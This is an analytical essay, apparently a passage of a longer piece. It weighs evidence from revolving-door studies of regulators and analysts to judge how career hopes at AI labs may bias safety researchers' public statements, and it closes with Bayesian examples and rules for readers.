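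In cases that ended in damages, SEC lawyers who later left for law firms had won larger sums than those who stayed. They were no more or less likely to refer cases for criminal prosecution or to charge the company's chief executive. Differences were clearest among lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. Compared with joining a typical firm, joining one at the 75th percentile of specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

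These lawyers may simply have been more able. deHaan and colleagues controlled for law school and experience, and pointed out that if ability explained everything, the best lawyers should have been tough whichever firm they joined. They also found some signs of favours. Among lawyers who joined the specialist firms, those based in Washington, close to senior officials, got weaker results on some measures, as did those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. In those cases the firms may have been paying more for contacts than for skill.

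The study covers only cases in which the SEC brought civil charges, and the SEC doesn't release data on companies it investigated but never charged. A lawyer who wanted to do a favour might find it safest to let an investigation lapse. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to test for this indirectly by looking at cases with heavy media coverage, where lawyers had less freedom to drop the charges. Outcomes in those cases were no different, which is mildly reassuring.

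A later review, *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019), called the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. A wider review, *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), found that the revolving door can appear desirable at some agencies but not at others.

*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) found both effects in the same group of people. Kempf followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who between 2000 and 2009 rated 24,406 securities built from mortgages and other loans. Investment banks created and sold these securities, and 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious bank in that business. A separate team at Moody's corrected ratings over time, so Kempf measured an analyst's accuracy by how much that team changed the analyst's ratings. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products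 at the same time were 78% more likely to be hired by one of these banks, an increase of 5.5 percentage points.

Banks might have picked the most talented analysts, so Kempf also looked at what happened when the same analyst's chances of a bank job changed. She used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff, and departures of colleagues who had started in the same year but rated other kinds of securities. When an analyst's chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by an estimated 38% to 44%, apparently because the hope of a job made people work harder.

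Optimism didn't improve an analyst's overall chances of getting a job at a bank, but analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's securities were more likely to get a job at that bank. An analyst could therefore be more accurate overall than their colleagues and still be too optimistic about one bank's securities.

Kempf compared analysts with others at Moody's. If all of them were too generous in the years before the financial crisis, even the most accurate could have been far too generous. Her study is therefore limited evidence of the ratings' quality, though this doesn't affect her finding that job prospects made analysts more careful. The patent study has a similar limitation, because it would not detect leniency that every examiner showed to every firm.

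Patent examiners who do favours for future employers may also be skilled. Examiners who later left for law firms granted patents that received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, excluding those granted to future employers or nearby firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to read much into this, but it resembles Kempf's result.

### How many people move

News reports about the revolving door often rely on counts of how many people move between regulators and the companies they regulate. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad published such a count for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*, reports that they identified 55 reviewers who had worked on approvals of drugs for cancer and blood diseases between 2001 and 2010. About 27 were still at the FDA, 15 had gone to work or consult for drug companies, and 8 could not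 be traced. If all 8 had gone to drug companies, the total would be 23 of the 55, or 42%.

Prasad told Time, in *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?*, that he didn't think there was "overt collusion", but he worried that reviewers who had an industry career in mind would be less likely to take a firm stand. His worry is reasonable, but the count can't test it, because it doesn't compare the decisions of reviewers who left with those of reviewers who stayed. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a review of the medical literature, nevertheless cites the 15 reviewers while arguing that the expectation of industry jobs creates bias at the FDA.

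The share of people who move is a poor guide to whether they do favours for future employers. It was 27% among the drug reviewers and the Moody's analysts, and 31% among the SEC lawyers. Yet the lawyers who left had been tougher, if anything, and the analysts whom banks hired were more accurate. Anthropic has hired more than 35% of its past fellows, which shows that many fellows have a career incentive, but not whether it makes them judge Anthropic more kindly or just do better work.

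The public can lose useful research even when companies hire the most skilful people. *When Public Information Goes Private* (2025) examines stock analysts who stop publishing research and join investment firms. These analysts tend to be more accurate than others, as the display-of-skill hypothesis predicts. After they leave, share prices reflect information less well, especially for companies that are complex or that few analysts cover. AI evaluation is also complex and few people do it, so the public could lose useful work if a lab hired one of METR's best researchers, even if that researcher had never done the lab a favour.

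### What decides which effect wins

The table compares the professions on two conditions that could explain the different results.

| Who judges | Who may hire them | Does the employer gain from a kind judgement? | Can others check the judgement later? | Stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Law firms that file applications | Yes | Slowly, from citations | Favours |
| Analysts who rate companies | Companies they rate | Yes | Slowly, from repayment and market prices | Favours, but small |
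| Stock analysts | Companies they cover | Yes | Yes, when profits come out | Favours |
| SEC lawyers | Law firms that defend companies | Only if it is defending that case | Partly, from penalties | Skill |
| Analysts who rate loan-based securities | Investment banks | Only on its own securities | Yes, from corrections and losses | Skill overall, favours to particular banks |

Whether the future employer gains from the individual judgement seems to matter most. A law firm gains little if an SEC lawyer goes easy on another firm's client, but it can benefit from hiring someone who knows how to win such cases. At Moody's, the same analysts did the same kind of work under the same checks, but rating a bank's securities optimistically improved their job prospects only at that bank.

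Checking judgments against later results probably helps, because an employer can't reward accuracy it can't see. But such checks don't reliably prevent favours. Anyone can compare an analyst's forecast with the profits a company announces every few months, yet Lourie still found biased forecasts. The analysts may have cared more about pleasing their next employer than about a forecasting record they would soon no longer need.

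It also matters how specific the likely employer is. An analyst who wants to work at one bank knows whom to please, whereas someone who might end up at any of fifty has more reason to build a general reputation. This also fits the finding that stock analysts showed no change when they spent a year elsewhere first. But patent examiners were generous to whole neighbourhoods of law firms, so the prospect of a job can influence people's judgment even when they don't know exactly who will hire them. It may be enough that all the likely employers want the same thing.

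This explanation comes from comparing five studies of professions that also differ in pay, supervision and the kind of person who joins them. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier research on bank examiners, which compared states or periods, tended not to find favours either. Comparisons that broad could easily miss leniency towards one bank.

### How safety researchers compare

Safety researchers mostly can't do a future employer the kind of favour that patent examiners can. They issue no licences or ratings, and Anthropic doesn't need a MATS fellow's approval to release a model. The company gains very little if a fellow writes a flattering paper about Claude, and it would probably learn more about the fellow from a difficult experiment done well. For most technical work, then, the display-of-skill hypothesis should fit better, and the hope of a lab job may well improve the research.

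Independent evaluators are closer to rating analysts, because a report from METR or Apollo Research that finds a new model acceptably safe can help a lab reassure customers and governments. UK AISI also resembles the patent office, because its staff could earn much more at a company they test. A patent examiner whose salary went from $104,000 to $160,000 would gain 54%, and the pay gap between UK AISI and Anthropic's London office is wider. METR's salaries are close to the labs', so, apart from shares, its staff have less to gain by moving.

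Researchers can also help a lab by leaving something out. A patent examiner has to decide every application that arrives, and a rating analyst has to give a rating, so economists can check whether they were lenient. A safety researcher who doesn't want to offend OpenAI can write about something else. The nearest equivalent is an SEC investigation that never leads to charges, which deHaan and colleagues couldn't observe. The studies that measured favours may therefore understate what could happen in a field where people choose their own subjects.

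Others can rerun a researcher's experiments, but an opinion that a lab's safeguards are good enough is hard to check even in hindsight, because a year without a disaster could mean that the safeguards worked or that nothing tested them. Moody's had a separate team that reviewed old ratings, but nobody systematically reviews researchers' opinions of the labs. Researchers therefore risk little embarrassment by being too generous to a lab, and may wait years for credit if their criticism is right.

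The likely employers are few and easy to identify. A fellow with an Anthropic mentor knows which lab is most likely to offer a job, much as a Moody's analyst might have had one bank in mind. The labs also have similar interests on broad questions, such as whether anyone should build more powerful models. In this they resemble the law firms that patent examiners favoured as a group.

If safety researchers behave like the stock analysts Lourie studied, those who hope to join Anthropic will be too kind to Anthropic and too harsh on rivals such as OpenAI. A reader who saw only their criticism of OpenAI could easily take it as proof of independence.

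Many safety researchers entered the field because they think advanced AI could kill a great many people, and few patent examiners can feel that strongly about the inventions they assess. This concern should make favours to future employers less common than in the other professions, because it can make keeping quiet harder. But it can also make a lab job more attractive.

On balance, the evidence from other professions suggests that career incentives lead safety researchers to run better experiments but to judge particular labs somewhat too kindly. The second conclusion is less certain because it relies on a comparison with people who had more obvious favours to offer.

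### Waiting periods

Some professions make people wait before they can work for a company they used to judge. Under US law, a public company can't hire its auditor's former staff into key positions for at least a year. Former staff of the European Medicines Agency have to report new jobs for two years, according to Mezher, and the agency can bar certain work related to what they did in their last three years there.

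Kempf's results support narrow restrictions on moves from rating agencies to banks. Banning all such moves would remove the incentive for analysts to rate accurately in the hope of a bank job. A ban on joining a bank whose securities the analyst had recently rated would instead target favourable ratings for future employers. METR or UK AISI could similarly ask staff not to join a lab for a year after assessing one of its models, but leave them free to join others.

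Such a rule could make hiring harder for evaluation organisations, which already struggle to recruit. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that limits on later jobs can put talented people off joining the patent office. A waiting period would also make little sense for most fellows, who join a programme partly to find their next job and can't go a year without one. It is also unclear how well a waiting period would work. The stock analysts who spent a year elsewhere showed no bias, but they may not have been planning to join those companies when they wrote their reports. An evaluator who already hoped to join Anthropic could still judge it leniently and then wait out the period.

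## How much weight to give what safety researchers say

Waiting periods and better jobs outside the labs could make researchers freer in future, but readers have to decide now how much to believe what they say. Much of that decision depends on the argument's fifth premise, that experts' public opinions are more favourable to labs than their private ones.

Working for a lab does not seem to stop researchers from saying publicly how dangerous they think AI is. Lab staff such as Evan Hubinger give frightening estimates under their own names. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70%, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

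Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk, and the share was similar in industry and academia. If working for a company made researchers overstate or understate that risk, the two groups should differ. But "industry" covers far more companies than the frontier labs, and the survey had no question about whether any lab behaves responsibly.

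What safety researchers say publicly about AI labs is probably biased in the labs' favour. Some researchers admit to holding back criticism of labs, and people in several other professions were somewhat too kind to their future employers. Nobody has measured the size of this bias among safety researchers. If Loury is right, harsh criticism reaches the public while moderate criticism doesn't, so a reader can't correct for the bias by making every opinion of a lab a little less favourable. It helps to work out how much a criticism or a silence should change the reader's mind.

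### One criticism and one silence

Suppose a lab lets its AI agents work with little monitoring, and a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that this is unsafe. A researcher has studied the practice. Suppose also that researchers who are free to speak criticise unsafe practices 80% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time.

Suppose 100 of 200 practices like this are unsafe. A free researcher criticises 80 of the unsafe ones and 10 of the safe ones. Of the 90 criticised practices, 80 are unsafe, so a criticism raises the chance that a practice is unsafe from 50% to 89%. The researcher says nothing about the other 110, of which 20 are unsafe, so silence lowers the chance from 50% to 18%.

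This is Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from a probability and revising it according to how much more likely the evidence is under one possibility than the other. A criticism is eight times as likely if the practice is unsafe as if it is safe, so it multiplies the odds that the practice is unsafe by eight.

Now suppose that career incentives suppress half of all criticism. The researcher publicly criticises 40 of the unsafe practices and 5 of the safe ones, so the share of criticised practices that are unsafe is still 89%. But the researcher is now silent about 155 practices, of which 60 are unsafe, so silence lowers the chance that a practice is unsafe only to 39%. The criticism is as informative as before, but silence has lost most of its power to reassure.

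A criticism remains equally strong evidence only if the incentive to keep quiet suppresses sound and mistaken criticisms in the same proportion. Suppose that without this incentive researchers would publish 80 sound criticisms and 10 mistaken ones, so that each has an 89% chance of being sound. If researchers who fear for their careers publish only when they are very sure, the incentive might suppress half of the sound criticisms and four-fifths of the mistaken ones. That would leave 40 sound criticisms and 2 mistaken ones, raising the chance to 95%. If instead careful researchers keep quiet while careless ones carry on, 40 sound criticisms and all 10 mistaken ones might remain, and the chance would fall to 80%. Even then, readers should take the criticism seriously.

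### Ten researchers who say nothing

If ten researchers have studied a practice and none has complained, whether a reader can reasonably feel safer depends on why they stayed silent.

If the incentive affects each researcher independently, the silence of all ten is very reassuring. Each researcher's silence multiplies the odds that the practice is unsafe by 60/95, or about 0.63. Together, ten silences lower the chance that it is unsafe from 50% to about 1%.

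But suppose all ten hope to join the same lab and have heard the same rumour about how it treats critics. In half of cases the rumour silences all of them, and in the other half it silences none. Of the 200 practices, the researchers then stay silent about 100 because of the rumour, and half of those are unsafe. They can speak freely about the other 100, and at least one of them will almost certainly criticise each of the 50 unsafe ones. Nobody will criticise roughly 17 of the 50 safe ones. In total, nobody criticises about 117 practices, of which 50 are unsafe, so the chance that an uncriticised practice is unsafe is 43%.

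That is higher than the 39% after a single silence, so ten silent researchers are less reassuring here than one. Among ten researchers who were free to speak, at least one would probably criticise even a safe practice by mistake. When nobody does, the most likely explanation is that something is keeping them all quiet. The rumour accounts for 100 of the 117 silences, or 85%.

The table repeats the calculation for other strengths of the incentive. In the last column, the percentage on the left is the chance that the incentive silences all ten researchers.

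| Criticism suppressed | Chance unsafe after one criticism | After one silence | After ten silences, separate causes | After ten silences, one shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 18% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 25% | 89% | 30% | 0.02% | 33% |
| 50% | 89% | 39% | 1% | 43% |
| 75% | 89% | 45% | 12% | 47% |

Real cases fall somewhere between the last two columns. Applicants to one lab share more of an incentive than ten people spread across universities, government and several labs. But even a 25% chance of a shared cause makes a large difference, because when ten people stay silent, the chance is still 33% rather than 0.02%.

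This assumes that the ten researchers have studied the practice and are allowed to discuss it. Most researchers who say nothing about a lab's monitoring have never looked at it, and some of those who have are bound by confidentiality, so silence from either group is not evidence for or against the monitoring.

If one of the ten speaks up and also hopes to join the lab, that suggests the others could have spoken too, which makes their silence more informative. Criticism from a professor who would never work there is good evidence about the practice, but it doesn't help explain why the applicants are quiet.

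### When agreement adds little

The same problem affects praise. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between rival experts, and whether counting the experts on each side helps. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's opinion, however many followers there are.

Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement can add no evidence even if that expert doesn't blindly follow the first. It adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose an Anthropic researcher calls the company's safety plan adequate, and is twice as likely to say so if it's true as if it's false. A reader who began 50% confident that the plan is adequate should move to 67%. If an equally reliable colleague reached the same opinion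 separately, the reader should move to 80%, and with ten such researchers in total, to 99.9%. But if the colleague would have agreed with the first researcher 90% of the time whether or not the plan was adequate, the reader should stay at 67%.

A second researcher's opinion can still add evidence when both researchers work at the same lab. The second might have run a separate experiment, or checked the first's reasoning for mistakes and found none. Goldman counts an opinion formed in either way as partly independent.

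Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can provide evidence in at least one way, through their choice of whom to follow. If a researcher carefully compared four labs before joining Anthropic, their choice is some evidence about Anthropic, even if they have repeated their colleagues' opinions ever since.

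Wright (2024) shows in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that no purely formal proof could establish that more independent groups are more reliable. Influence between experts can even help, such as when one explains to another why an alternative must be wrong, using facts the second already knew but hadn't put together. Wright thinks independence is valuable because it lets a group attack a claim from more directions. Ten identical experts who never spoke to each other wouldn't do this, because they would all check the same evidence in the same way.

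On this view, a shared employer is a problem partly because it gives people similar information and habits of thought, and better career protection wouldn't change that. Approval of a safety plan by an Anthropic researcher, a METR evaluator and a computer security academic is therefore worth more than approval by ten members of one Anthropic team.

Safety researchers who give similar warnings may not have reached their views independently. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes Dario Amodei describing OpenAI's safety team in 2017 as himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. Christiano later spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Both men take the danger very seriously, but they had written a paper together and worked on the same team, so readers shouldn't assume that each discovered it separately. Many younger safety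 researchers learned the arguments from the same few writers.

Goldman also worries about biases that affect a whole field, since a layperson who consults more of its members will only hear the same bias again. One of his examples is a research community that exaggerates its evidence to attract funding. AI safety research would get little money if AI weren't dangerous, so safety researchers share a reason to find danger as well as a reason to be polite to the labs.

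### Reassurance and statements against interest

The hope of a lab job makes some claims suspect and others more convincing. Reassurances about a lab from people who work there or would like to are the most suspect. For comparison, Goldman cites a 1999 review of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because companies may sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Either way, a favourable conclusion is less informative when it comes from a company's study, because those studies rarely reach unfavourable ones.

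Self-interest is a much weaker explanation when a lab's own researcher says that the lab's safeguards are failing, because the claim could harm the person making it. How much weight the claim deserves depends on how serious that harm could be, and who would bear it. Few people would risk millions of dollars for a view they didn't hold. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

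Kokotajlo later founded a nonprofit that warns about AI. His refusal in 2024 is still strong evidence that he was sincere, but his later warnings no longer go against his interests in the same way, because warning people is now his job. Similarly, Geoffrey Irving's past work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind does not make his estimate of a roughly 50% chance of human extinction a statement against his employer's interest.

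Some official warnings do a company little harm. US law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and a company that leaves one out may face lawsuits later. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic's filing also contains a founders' letter that presents the company as existing largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers.

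Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Ortutay quotes one passage in which Anthropic warns that inadequate safety measures could lead to accidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. The filing shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the danger worth listing, but it's much weaker evidence than a researcher's unprompted criticism.

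### Whether warnings serve the labs

Many critics doubt that warnings about AI go against the labs' interests. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls them "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. A machine that could destroy humanity sounds worth a large investment, and the danger gives conscientious people a reason to build it before someone worse does. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, also thinks fear has been an excellent sales pitch, though she notes that Sam Altman and his peers now warn about job losses instead of extinction.

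*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) criticises the industry's talk of existential risk as a distraction. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. AI executives instead talked about the end of civilisation in 2023, while European politicians were negotiating rules on discrimination and deepfakes. Some of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models that year, including Elon Musk, didn't observe one themselves.

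But the comparison with tobacco and nuclear power can support the opposite conclusion. If those industries were right that talk of disaster is bad for business, an AI company that talks about it is probably hurting its own business. Kayser-Bril's better evidence is the failure to observe the moratorium, because people who believed their own warning would have had a reason to act on it. Even that evidence is ambiguous, since a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind the others.

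Alexander replies that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. This is compatible with the 3% in the London survey, because people can think extinction is fairly likely and still worry more about criminals using AI next year. The same profession can easily look alarmed or calm depending on the question asked.

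His second point is that the labs' leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. That makes it very hard to believe he invented the danger to promote Anthropic. But Jacobin's Seymour accepts that Hubinger and Jacob Coxon believe what they say. He objects that their belief is useful to the industry. A sincere warning can also be good advertising, and a company may repeat it more often for that reason.

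Altman's record doesn't fit the advertising theory well. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against racing to build superintelligence, points out that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. When he testified to Congress in 2023, he listed concerns including privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity, but not extinction. Someone who wanted to frighten politicians into protecting OpenAI from competitors would hardly have left it out.

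The objection is strongest against general claims about how powerful AI is about to become, and weakest against specific claims that a lab is doing something badly. But specific stories can also mislead. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) criticises OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-4 for including a frightening story about the model without mentioning the human prompts and interventions involved. Readers should look for those details before treating such a story as an admission.

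### Whether insiders deserve more trust or less

Lab researchers know things that outsiders don't. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) disagrees with many of them about the future but admits that they have correctly forecast AI's abilities "again and again", and better than he could have.

He still thinks readers should discount their warnings. In his experience, many people at the labs, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch and work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. He thinks they overestimate how quickly AI will improve itself because they overlook the human decisions and limited resources that slow research. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously.

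Brangus recommends a discount in the other direction, and would be very skeptical of Anthropic employees' beliefs about how well alignment is going. Both discounts could be right, because colleagues who spend all day together might become too confident that AI is about to change everything and that their own company will handle it well.

The value of inside knowledge depends on the question. A lab researcher's knowledge probably outweighs their bias when the question is what a new model can do or whether a safeguard worked in testing, especially if outsiders can later check the answer. A good record on this year's models lends only limited support to a researcher's forecast of human extinction, because nobody has a track record in forecasting extinction. Whether a company should risk other people's lives for the benefits of AI is partly a moral question, on which its engineers have no special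 authority.

None of these reasons for doubt shows that a claim is false. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that whether chief executives profit from discussing danger is relevant to how far to trust them, but has no effect on how a very intelligent machine would behave. Bias doesn't show that a reassurance is false either. Suppose a lab's spokesperson would call a practice safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it weren't. A reader who thought the practice was 50% likely to be safe should raise that to about 51% after hearing the spokesperson call it safe. The reader shouldn't lower the estimate, because even a very biased speaker isn't more likely to call a practice safe when it's dangerous than when it's safe.

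In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero distinguishes having no good reason to trust an expert's sincerity from having a good reason to distrust it. Most readers are in the first position with most safety researchers, so they should go back to the evidence rather than assume the opposite of what they have heard.

### Rules for a reader

1. Find out what the claim is about. If a researcher has published an experiment that others can repeat, it matters very little where they hope to work. If the claim is that a lab is trustworthy, it matters a great deal.

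2. Give a specific criticism of a lab nearly full weight when it comes from someone who works there or wants to. Check first whether the speaker has already lined up a job for which the criticism is an advantage.

3. Treat reassurance from the same people as weak evidence that things are fine, and never as evidence that they aren't. Reassurance is worth more from someone with nothing to gain by it.

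4. Ignore silence unless the researcher has studied the question and is free to discuss it. Silence means most when it comes from someone who has criticised the same lab before, because that person has shown that they are willing to.

5. Count separate sources of information, not people. Forty signatures from one company may amount to two or three independent opinions, and the same is true of forty activists who have all read the same book.

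6. Look at how each side answers the other's best objection. Goldman thinks a layperson can sometimes tell which of two experts keeps producing rebuttals and which never does, even without being able to judge the rebuttals. He warns that a polished speaker can create the same impression.

7. Keep a record of forecasts that anyone will be able to check later. A layperson can't work out when the next solar eclipse will be, but on the day they can see whether the astronomer was right. A researcher's prediction that a lab will publish a risk assessment before its next release works in the same way.

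8. Apply the same discounts to the labs' critics. Some of them depend on donors who expect alarm, sell books about the danger or would find it embarrassing to change their minds, and their arguments can still be correct.
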